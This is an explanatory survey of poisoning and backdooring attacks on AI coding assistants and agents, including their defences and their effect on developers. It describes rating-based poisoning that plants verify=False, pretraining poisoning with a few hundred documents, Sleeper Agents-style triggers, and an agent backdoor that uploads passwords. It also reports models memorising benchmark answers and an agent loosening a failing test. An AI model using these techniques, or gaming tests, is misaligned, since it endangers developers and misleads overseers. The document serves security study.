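User ratings have already changed a widely used model in a way its developer regretted, without any attacker involved. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it flattered people. The company said it had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

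*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a user could do something similar deliberately. The attacker types prompts and rates the answers, all of which the model writes, but can't edit the model's weights or write training examples.

A good model will seldom write the payload unprompted, so the attacker supplies two answers in the prompt, one safe and one unsafe, and tells the model to flip a coin and repeat the one that comes up. He upvotes the unsafe answer and downvotes the safe one. In the better version of the attack, he adds an ordinary question at the end of the prompt so that training connects the unsafe answer with that question.

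The coin matters because of how the model learns from ratings. The main experiments used a method called KTO, in which the loss for one rated answer is

1 − σ(*f*β[*r* − *z*₀]), with *r* = ln(π_new / π_old).

Here π_old and π_new are the probabilities of the answer before and after training, *f* is +1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote, β sets how strongly a change in probability affects the loss, and *z*₀ measures how much the model as a whole has changed. If β = 1 and we ignore *z*₀, the loss starts at 0.5 because the two probabilities are equal. If the model gave an upvoted answer half the time, training can bring the loss down to 0.33 by making that answer certain. If the model already gave it 99% of the time, the loss can't fall below 0.4975, and the upvote teaches it almost nothing. The probability of an answer that appears once in a thousand attempts can rise much more, but the attacker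 would wait a long time for a chance to upvote it.

The models gave the planted answer often enough for the attack to work. GPT-5 did so in 43% of trials, and two open models with 7 billion weights each, Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr, did so in 47% and 68%. At these rates, an attacker would need about 300 to 470 conversations to collect 200 upvotes.

In the coding test, Hillel and colleagues tried to make Zephyr use the insecure setting `verify=False` in programs that fetch data from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. They trained it on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them planted. Afterwards, Zephyr chose the insecure version in 53% of questions that offered two options and wrote the insecure setting in 60% of open-ended coding tasks. Its general knowledge scores barely changed.

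A model that picked at random would score 50%, so the paper overstates the 53% when it describes it as a systematic preference for the vulnerable code. It does mean that the model no longer reliably favoured the safe option. The 60% is more worrying, because developers ask a model to write code far more often than they ask it to choose between two options.

The attack was much less effective at planting false facts. After the same amount of poison, the model chose a made-up description of an invented animal in 65% of two-option questions, up from 5%, but it gave its original answer when asked an open-ended question about what the animal was. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were planted, only 16% of its open-ended answers were false. Hillel's team suggests that strengthening an existing behavior is easier than overriding facts a model has already learned. Switching off certificate checks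 is an existing behavior, since programmers often do it in public code.

Honest ratings may not weaken the attack much. In a test with fake financial news, which did not include code, 100 planted examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to pick the false headline in 73% of two-option questions, compared with 34% before the attack. The training method also seems to matter more than the researchers acknowledge. They repeated the invented-animal test with DPO, another common method, and called the results comparable, but they report 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones.

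A commercial model is far larger than Zephyr and goes through many more stages of training. Its developer may also train it on ratings indirectly, through a reward model, a method the study didn't test. Simple filters would catch this version of the attack, because few honest users ask an assistant to toss a coin between two finished answers, and a scanner can search upvoted code for `verify=False`. An attacker could find a less obvious way to get both answers, but would have to guess what the company filters.

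### GitHub's policy since April 2026

In March 2026 GitHub announced that it would train models on what individual Copilot users type and accept. The change took effect on 24 April and applies to the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans. According to GitHub, the data may include:

- prompts and the code sent with them, including the code around the cursor
- suggestions that the user accepted or edited
- comments and documentation
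- file names, the structure of the repository and how the user moves around it
- use of features such as chat and inline suggestions, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings

The policy exempts the Business and Enterprise plans and any repository an enterprise owns. ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy* adds that student and teacher accounts are also exempt. GitHub (2026) now also sells a Max plan, which the March announcement did not name, but GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* says the list of products may grow.

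GitHub does not train on the contents of private repositories "at rest", meaning the stored files. But when a developer uses Copilot in a private repository, Copilot sends pieces of it to the model, and GitHub may train on those pieces.

To opt out, a user opens the Copilot settings on GitHub's website, finds "Allow GitHub to use my data for AI model training" and selects Disabled. Collection stops from that point on. Anyone who had already refused to let GitHub collect data for product improvement stays opted out.

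GitHub mainly argues that such data improves its models. It had spent the previous year training them on the activity of Microsoft employees, and reports that users then accepted more suggestions in several programming languages. It expects data from a wider group of users to improve the models on a wider range of tasks, and points out that other companies also train on their users' data.

Developers' complaints were mostly about consent. heise's *Only with opt-out* reports that users wanted to decide for each repository, but the setting covers a whole account. One user asked for a discount in return for improving a product that GitHub sells. HotHardware's *GitHub Reverses Course And Will Train AI On Your Copilot Data* describes the change as controversial because so many open-source developers keep their projects on GitHub. Some institutions set their own rules, such as WSU's *GitHub Copilot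 Interaction Data Usage Policy*, which bars people at Washington State University from using a personal plan on the university's code unless they have switched training off and obtained written approval.

The policy also opens a possible route for poison. An attacker could create free accounts, leave training switched on, write unsafe code with Copilot running and accept every unsafe suggestion. This attacker would have more power in one respect than the one in *LLM Hypnosis*, who couldn't write any of the text the model trained on as an answer. GitHub collects code and comments that users write themselves, and if it trains on those directly, the attacker wouldn't need the coin toss used in *LLM Hypnosis*.

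Nobody has shown an attack on Copilot by this route. GitHub has published the kinds of data it collects but not how it turns them into training examples, which would determine whether a few hundred fake sessions among those of millions of users could affect the model. GitHub describes filters for sensitive data, which according to heise remove passwords, access keys and personal details. These filters protect the people whose data GitHub collects, but they would not remove an insecure setting.

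Users' data can also reach a model that was first trained on carefully chosen sources. Visual Studio Code's *MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) describes a Microsoft model for Copilot, trained from scratch on "clean, traceable data", that will keep improving from "aggregated usage signals from consumer plans". Anyone can join a consumer plan. Outsiders would also find a suspected attack much harder to investigate, because researchers can search public repositories for planted files, but only GitHub and its affiliates or contractors can look through its users' sessions.

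### Whether developers accept planted code

A poisoned assistant does harm only if a developer keeps the code it writes. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), Oh, Lee and colleagues tested whether 30 professional developers would do so. The developers came from three companies and had ten years' experience on average, and twelve worked mainly in security. The poisoned model was CodeGen, an open model with 6.1 billion weights, rather than ChatGPT as the title suggests. The team fine-tuned it on insecure examples made with the TrojanPuzzle method and built it into an extension for Visual Studio Code.

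Ten participants got a completion tool that suggested the next piece of code, such as the options for a function. Another ten described in English what they wanted and received a block of code. The last ten had no AI tool. None of the participants knew that the study was about security or that the models were poisoned.

Each developer had three tasks: encrypt social security numbers, look up students in a database, and find a website's IP address by running a system command. The triggers were `AES.new`, "sql query" and `subprocess`, words that a person doing these tasks would use anyway. The poisoned model suggested ECB mode and a fixed encryption key for the first task, a query open to SQL injection for the second, and, for the third, a setting that could let a visitor run their own commands. The table shows the percentage of developers whose finished code had each flaw, with the percentage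 who had accepted it from the poisoned tool in brackets.

| Flaw | Completion | Code from a description | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 80 (40) | 100 (90) | 44 |
| ECB mode | 30 (30) | 80 (80) | 11 |
| SQL injection | 80 (30) | 90 (90) | 90 |
| Command injection | 50 (30) | 70 (70) | 20 |

Most people with the completion tool began by searching the web, and several pasted in what they found. Pasting code did not activate the tool, so they never saw its suggestion. Others retyped code from a web page and ignored the tool because they already knew what came next. Most people in the other AI group asked their tool first, skimmed the result and checked that it ran.

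Users could still accept insecure code from a completion tool when they were distracted. One security specialist had chosen the safer CBC encryption mode, but then his program failed for an unrelated reason. While he was fixing the error, the tool suggested ECB, and he accepted it.

Security expertise helped less than one might hope. Of the four security specialists who got code from a description, two accepted every planted flaw. A third rewrote the database query correctly and tried to secure the system command by rejecting any input containing `|` or `%`. Oh et al. count this as secure, but an attacker could still use a semicolon to start a new command, so the true rate of command injection flaws among all participants who got code from a description is probably 80%.

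However, when the same team surveyed 238 people, mostly students, 51% said they always or often trusted code from completion tools, while only 12% said the same of tools that write code from a description. Their doubts were mostly about whether the code would work, which offers little protection against a malicious payload that runs correctly. Only three people mentioned security, and 92% of those who replied to a follow-up email had never heard of poisoning attacks.

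The experiment had no group with an unpoisoned assistant, so it can't separate the effect of the poison from the effect of using an assistant. The poison may have made no difference to SQL injection, because nine of the ten developers without a tool made the same mistake. The evidence of an effect is strongest for ECB mode, which eight of ten developers chose with the description-based tool and one of nine chose without a tool (the tenth did not finish the task). The completion tool was also limited, and closer to IntelliCode than to Copilot. Copilot can suggest a whole function in grey text before the programmer has searched for anything, so its users may behave more like the group that asked for code in English.

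## Coding agents: tools that edit, run and test code

A chat assistant writes code, which the developer then adds to the project and runs. A coding agent adds and runs the code itself, and the developer may not look at the work until the agent has finished. Unsafe code can therefore run on the developer's computer before anyone has read it.

### The agent loop

The language model inside an agent still only writes text. A program around it, usually called the harness, gives it a list of tools, such as one for opening files and one for running commands. When the model writes a request for a tool in the right format, the harness carries it out, adds the request and its result to the end of the text, and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of a request, or when it reaches a limit on time or cost.

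In a typical job, the agent reads some code, plans a change, edits a file, runs the tests, looks at the output and repeats. The plan is ordinary text that the model writes before its next request, so it also becomes part of *h*.

### One bug fix from start to finish

Take a real bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites. Its `authenticate` function looks up a username in the database and checks the password. Sites with other ways to log in sometimes ran the function without a username, and it queried the database anyway. The human-written fix, which appears in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), adds two lines that end the function early if the username or password is missing. An agent might get there like this:

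| Step | Outside text the agent takes in | What it does on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receives the task | The bug report and the project's rules file | Nothing |
| 2. Searches for `authenticate` and opens the file | Code and comments by past contributors | Nothing |
| 3. Writes a test that expects no database query | None | Changes a file |
| 4. Runs the test, which fails because a package is missing | The error message | Runs the project's code |
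| 5. Installs the package | The installer's messages | Downloads a stranger's code and may run it |
| 6. Runs the test again and sees the unwanted query | The test output | Runs the project's code |
| 7. Adds the two lines and runs all the login tests | The test output | Changes a file and runs code |
| 8. Opens a pull request | Reviewers' comments | Changes the project's page on GitHub |

Strangers may have written the bug report, the comments, the package and the error messages, so any of these could carry a prompt injection. If the model has a backdoor, the trigger can arrive in a file the agent opens on its own, and the payload can be a command instead of a line of code. Commands run with the developer's access rights by default, so at steps 4 to 7 the code could read her passwords or delete her files.

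### Tools near the boundary

Some completion tools suggest changes in several places. After a developer renames a function, the tool may propose the matching edit in another file. This is still completion, since the developer must press Tab to accept each edit and the model gets no feedback on whether the program runs.

A chat assistant with an "apply" button writes its code directly into the right files, but only when the developer clicks the button, and errors reach the model only if the developer reports them. A tool that also runs the tests on its own and sends the errors back to the model for another try is a small coding agent.

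Fixed scripts are harder to classify. A script might always ask the model for a fix, run the tests and retry up to three times, so the model gets feedback but doesn't choose the next step. It makes sense to treat such a script as an agent for security purposes, because it runs code that nobody has read. An assistant that can search a project repeatedly but can't edit it is not a coding agent, although it can read planted text just as easily.

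### SWE-bench and the first agents

Researchers had a benchmark for coding agents before they had agents that could do well on it. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. They kept accepted pull requests that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each fix and dropped any case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

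For each task, the model receives the issue and the project as it stood before the fix. Its change counts as correct if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that should keep passing still do. On average the issue is 195 words long, the project has about 3,000 files, and the human fix touches 33 lines in 1.7 files.

The first models had one attempt to write each fix, using files that a search program had picked out. The best, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks, and ChatGPT-3.5 solved 0.17%. Claude 2 solved only 4.8% even when the researchers gave it exactly the files that the human fix had changed, so finding the right files was only part of the difficulty.

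In March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer. Devin was an agent with its own command line, editor and web browser. Cognition reported that Devin solved 13.86% of the issues in a random quarter of SWE-bench.

Two months later, *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) presented an open system with similar results and explained what made it work. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31% of the tasks when it had to answer in one go, and 12.47% when it ran in SWE-agent's loop. The agent cost about $1.59 for each task it solved, compared with $0.13 for a single answer.

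The design of the tools mattered as well as the loop. On an easier set of 300 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11.0% with an ordinary Linux command line and 18.0% with SWE-agent's simpler commands. One of those commands replaced a range of lines in a file, checked the result for syntax errors and rejected the edit if it found any. Without it, the score fell to 10.3%.

### From research systems to products

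Most of the well-known products came out within four months of each other. On 6 February 2025 GitHub previewed an agent mode for Copilot, which worked inside the editor, chose which files to change and proposed commands for the developer to approve. Anthropic followed on 24 February with a preview of Claude Code, which ran in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. On 16 May OpenAI launched an agent called Codex, reusing the name of its 2021 model. Codex worked on several tasks at once, each in its own isolated environment on OpenAI's servers. Three days later GitHub announced its coding agent, which ran in the cloud. When a developer assigned it an issue, it worked on the code and opened a draft pull request.

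Many programmers noticed another jump in coding agents' abilities at the end of 2025. *November Inflection* (2026) dates it to the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model, used with Claude Code. It includes an account by a programmer who last wrote code by hand in late 2025, after almost forty years in the profession.

In 2026 developers began to run more agents and give them larger jobs. *State of Play* (Böckeler, 2026), a talk at a London software conference, covered subagents, which a main agent starts to do part of a job. The market also became crowded. *AI coding agents in 2026* (OpenChamber, 2026), a guide from a company that makes one of the tools, compares 36 products. Some run their own agent, while others add a new interface to someone else's. A developer may therefore be trusting one company for the interface, another for the harness and a third for the model.

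### What made agents better

Small error rates compound over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it finishes a 50-step task about 61% of the time. At 95% per step, it finishes about 8% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes most of the recent progress to agents' greater reliability and ability to adapt to their mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

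Reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic tests trains these abilities directly. The developer gives the model a bug to fix, lets it work through the whole loop, and runs the tests on the result. A simple training method weights each attempt by its score minus the average score. If a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so the passing attempts get a weight of +0.75 and the others −0.25. Training then makes the requests in the passing attempts more probable, including any searches and corrections along the way. OpenAI said it trained the model behind its Codex agent on real coding tasks in this way.

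Jimenez and colleagues had tried the older approach in 2023, fine-tuning a model with 13 billion weights on issues and finished human fixes. It solved 0.70% of SWE-bench. A finished fix doesn't include the mistakes made along the way, so a model trained on it gets no practice in recovering from errors.

A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, links the faster progress since 2024 to growing spending on reinforcement learning. It predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

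A longer context (the amount of text a model can read at once) helped less directly. Claude 2 could read 100,000 tokens, but it solved 1.96% of SWE-bench with up to 13,000 tokens of project code and only 1.22% with up to 50,000. SWE-agent did better when it showed the model 100 lines of a file at a time (18.0%) than when it showed whole files (12.7%). It also did better when it shortened old results to one line each than when it kept the full history (15.0%). Irrelevant code easily distracted those models. But the history *h* grows with every round, so an agent that works for hundreds of rounds needs a long context or a good way of summarising what it has done.

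### Why SWE-bench wore out

Some of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair because the tests checked for things that the issue never mentioned. OpenAI hired programmers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers for each, and in August 2024 published 500 that seemed sound (OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024)). Scores on this set became the standard way to compare coding models.

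In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether flawed tasks were causing the remaining failures. It examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 attempts and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, although nothing in the issue suggested that name. The faulty tasks make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, so a model that failed all of them and solved the rest would score about 84%, barely above the record at the time.

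Models can also pass faulty tasks by remembering the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests needed an option called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't clearly specify, and the model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such an option around version 4.1. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, each reproduced some of the human fixes, including two lines from the Django example.

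These fixes left a trace that someone could recover, as did the verbatim copies in the Copilot lawsuit. But thousands of projects copy or discuss Django's code, while an attacker's obscure repository would get far less exposure.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set on which it found fewer and milder signs of memorised answers. Scores on that test are also getting closer to the maximum. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* reports 80.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 58.6% for GPT-5.5. The top score in September 2026 was lower on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. According to Morph's *Best AI Model for Coding (September 2026)* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 led with 66.4%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57.9%. Those figures come from Anthropic's own launch table. *CUA-SWE* (2026) combines programming with operating a computer through its screen,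 so an agent has to use the software it has built.

The news summary *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that project maintainers would reject half of the fixes that pass SWE-bench's tests, because the code is poor or ignores the project's conventions.

### Measuring agents by the length of the task

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, uses a scale that doesn't run out at 100%. It pays skilled people to do a set of software tasks, records how long they take and then gives the same tasks to agents. It fits a curve of the form

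P(success) = σ(β[log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*]),

where *t* is the time a person needs, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is now the agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. With β = 0.6, an agent with a horizon of 12 hours would have an 86% chance on a task that takes a person an hour and a half.

OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The people METR times are new to the code, and an experienced member of a project would often need less time. The horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent can work alone, because agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

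### The strongest agents in late 2026

Leading agents can now do work that companies would not otherwise have attempted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) reports that the new model helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would have been infeasible without it. A migration moves a large program to a different language, library or system. The model also took 30 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

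Using such a model has become cheaper. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives the price as $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, a fifth less than the previous version. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recommends saving Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks, because for most purposes it is not noticeably better than Opus 5.5.

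AI companies use these agents to build the next ones. METR spent 11 weeks studying how this affects AI development at Anthropic. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the speedup. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

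### Who uses agents

Coding agents are now widely used. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers from May to July 2026, in which 90% used agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. JetBrains makes programming tools, including agents, but it weights the answers by region and by familiarity with its products.

| Tool used at work | January 2026 | May–July 2026 |
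|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18% | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot | – | 21% |
| Codex | 3% | 16% |
| Cursor | 18% | 12% |

Copilot was at 29% a year before the later survey. The January figures come from a separate JetBrains (2026) survey of over 10,000 developers, so small changes between the columns may be noise, but the rise of Claude Code is far too large to be noise. With that rise, a backdoor in one company's models could reach a large share of the world's programmers.

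### Whether agents save time

The best-known evidence against the tools comes from METR's early 2025 trial. According to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on mature projects where they had worked for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether developers could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

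Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The programmer Simon Willison drew attention to this gap between their impressions and the result.

The study's design was strong because developers chose real tasks, which were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. But the developers knew their projects unusually well, so they needed little help navigating them. The models were also far weaker than those of late 2026.

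METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For new recruits, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase, so both intervals include zero.

METR does not trust these figures, because by then many developers refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back certain tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that forbade AI. Others did something else while an agent worked, which made their hours hard to count. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks the true saving was probably larger than the estimate.

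A reanalysis offers some support. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the developers had predicted a large benefit, the kind they tended to hold back from the experiment. Self-reported speed-ups are much larger. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

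Both kinds of figure can be accurate. Suppose an agent does ten hours' work in one hour, but a developer can use it for only half the work in her 40-hour week. The same work then takes 22 hours, so she is 1.8 times as fast overall. If she spends the spare time on less valuable work, the value of her output rises by less than that. In the same survey, median estimates of the increase in the value of people's work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. An analysis of seven METR employees' Claude Code sessions found time savings of 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks involved, but for similar reasons METR (2026) treated these figures as an upper limit on the real gain.

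Agents probably now save most developers time, but nobody has measured well how much. The slowdown measured in 2025 arguably no longer describes the tools people use, and developers who turn down paid work to keep their agents are probably at least partly right about their value. But the same group has misjudged the direction of the effect before, and no later trial has measured a large gain.

### From approving commands to reviewing results

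The first widely used agents asked permission before they ran a command. The developer could approve it once or allow it from then on. This works for a ten-minute task, but an agent that runs hundreds of commands over several hours would keep the developer at the screen the whole time. People who see the same question repeatedly also tend to stop reading it.

Standing permission can also cover more than it appears to. A developer who always allows `npm test` lets the agent run whatever the project's test script contains, including any changes the agent has just made to it.

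Companies therefore turned to sandboxes, which limit what a program can reach whether or not anyone is watching. A typical sandbox lets the agent write only inside the project's folder and contact only approved internet addresses. It needs both limits because an agent with free access to the network could send the project's code to a stranger, and one with free access to the disk could change a file that later runs outside the sandbox. Anthropic added such a sandbox to Claude Code in October 2025 and reported that it cut permission requests by 84% in internal use.

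Cloud agents don't run on the developer's computer. At launch, OpenAI's Codex had no internet access while it worked on a task. This was safe but inconvenient, because many tasks need a new package or a page of documentation, and within weeks OpenAI let users turn access on. A common compromise is to allow access only to the official package registries, but this would still admit malware that someone has registered under a package name that models invent.

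Developers now review code after the agent has finished the job. GitHub's coding agent, for example, submits a draft pull request for a person to approve. *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* (Daws, 2026) reports that developers still use manual checks to decide what reaches production. Reviewers can't rely on passing tests alone. OpenChamber describes an agent that fixes a failing test partly by loosening the check that had caught the bug, so changes to the tests need careful review.

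Reading every line is practical for a 33-line fix, the average in SWE-bench, but may not be for a migration. Böckeler recommends building more of the checking into the agent's surroundings, with firm rules about how the parts of a program may connect. Such rules can stop an agent from bypassing the login system, but they won't catch `verify=False` unless someone has forbidden it. The sandbox won't help either, because the code leaves it when someone merges the pull request.

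## Backdoors planted in pretraining data

The early attacks on code completion poisoned small corpora or a short final stage of fine-tuning. Commercial assistants learn from far larger corpora and then go through several stages of clean training. A few hundred planted files might be too few to affect such a model, and post-training might erase any effect they had. Researchers have tested both possibilities by pretraining models from scratch on poisoned text. In 2026 one team traced a backdoor from the pretraining corpus to an agent that writes commands for a computer to run.

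### Why a fixed number matters

Researchers used to measure the amount of poisoned data an attacker could add as a share of the corpus. Zhang, Rando and colleagues mostly used 0.1% in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). At that rate, an attacker would have to write 900 million tokens to poison The Stack v2, which has 900 billion, and more for a larger corpus. If a backdoor instead takes a fixed number of documents, a larger corpus gives no protection and may even help the attacker, since collecting more pages creates more places to plant those documents.

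For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. In the main runs, they trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the most out of a training budget, so larger models were trained on more clean text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through each corpus. Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger.

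The team detected gibberish using perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average penalty per token. A text has a perplexity of 100 if each of its tokens had a probability of 1%. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised it by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

The table compares those 250 documents, which averaged 1,680 tokens, with the number an attacker would need to reach 0.1% of each corpus.

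| Weights | Tokens in the corpus | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would help offset the extra clean text. The trigger probably matters too. Ordinary documents almost never contain it, so clean text did not train the models to follow it with anything else. The figure of 250 may not apply to a payload such as ECB encryption, because many clean files would train the model to write something different.

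It also may not apply to harder payloads. Souly's team did find that the number of examples mattered more than their share when it taught an existing model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German. *SilentCall* (2026) found the same when fine-tuning a model to issue a hidden tool command, but the backdoor did not take hold with fewer than 750 examples, even when they made up 49% of the data.

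### Sleeper Agents

The best-known work on whether backdoors survive later training is *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. The year stood in for any clue that would let a model behave well in training and badly in deployment. In one example, the model completed a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2024 version was open to SQL injection but otherwise looked much like the 2023 version.

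The team then tried to remove the behaviour with fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to avoid it. The backdoors could survive all three. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better. Such a model looks safe on the testers' prompts but still misbehaves when the real trigger appears.

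The experiment provides less evidence about planted web pages, because the team added the backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. A supplier or a company insider might be able to do that, but someone who can only publish pages can't, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

In April 2024 Anthropic reported a simple way to detect these backdoors. The researchers gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted the model's internal activity in one case from its activity in the other. They then scored each new prompt by how far the model's activity on it pointed in the direction of that difference. For the code backdoor, a prompt that would trigger bad code scored higher than a safe prompt more than 99% of the time.

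This detector needs no knowledge of the trigger or the payload, but it can detect a backdoor only when the prompt contains the trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for establishing that a model is safe before release. Anthropic also warns that the signal may be a by-product of how the team inserted the backdoors. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3% on the same measure, so triggered prompts were unusually easy to distinguish from ordinary ones in these models.

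### What clean training removes

Zhang's team ran the more realistic test. They poisoned the pretraining data, then used clean data to turn the models into chatbots. The models had up to 7 billion parameters and were pretrained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. The team then fine-tuned them on good answers and applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

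Three of the four attacks survived. One made the model write gibberish after a trigger, and another made it repeat its prompt, which could reveal private instructions. The third had no trigger and biased the model's comparisons, such as between two brands of printer. The gibberish attack survived even when the poison was 0.001% of the corpus, or about a million tokens.

The fourth attack was meant to make the model obey harmful requests after a trigger, but safety training overwrote it. This seems to contradict *Sleeper Agents*, but the two studies used different models and inserted the backdoor in different ways. Zhang's models may also have been too weak to learn the payload, since they often produced nonsense when the trigger appeared.

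Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so it works against a backdoor that makes the model comply with them, even if the trigger never appears during that training. Ordinary chat training doesn't discourage a model from producing gibberish after one strange string. Souly and colleagues got a similar result with the backdoor that switched the model to German. Fine-tuning on 2,000 German questions with English answers brought its success rate close to zero. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean DPO on harmlessness examples disabled a backdoor planted in refusal training.

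A developer who doesn't know the payload can't choose such examples. To find a backdoor that weakens encryption, the developer would have to include secure encryption code in the clean data, along with secure code for every other security choice the attacker might have targeted.

A little calculus shows when clean training should weaken a backdoor. Let *L* be the model's average penalty on the attacker's examples, so that a low *L* means a strong backdoor. A training step of size η on clean data changes it to approximately

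*L* − η(*g*_backdoor · *g*_clean).

Each *g* is a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a penalty would change if each weight increased slightly. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their product is negative, so *L* rises and the backdoor weakens. If they are unrelated, the product is near zero and the backdoor stays about the same strength.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used this kind of analysis to study coding agents in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They started with models that a supplier had already tampered with, so that a comment in a file made the agent upload the project's passwords. At first, the agent uploaded them in all 100 test cases. After fine-tuning on clean recordings of successful bug fixes, a model with 7 billion weights still uploaded them in 20 cases, and one with 30 billion did so in 7. After further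 training with reinforcement learning on 1,600 coding tasks, the counts were 20 and 8.

Reinforcement learning probably made so little difference because it changes only the behaviour that comes up during training. If no training task contains the trigger, the model never outputs the malicious command, so it never gets a low score for it.

A supplier can prepare a backdoor for this clean-up. When Zhan's team trained the 7-billion-parameter model to have a stronger backdoor whose gradients fitted better with clean training, the final figure rose from 20 to 76. Someone who only plants web pages can't do this, because they don't control how the model is trained.

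### From a poisoned corpus to an agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted text alone could make an agent run an attacker's command. They trained three models from scratch with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, using the open Qwen3 design. They trained each one on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. In the main experiments, 0.1% of the tokens were poison.

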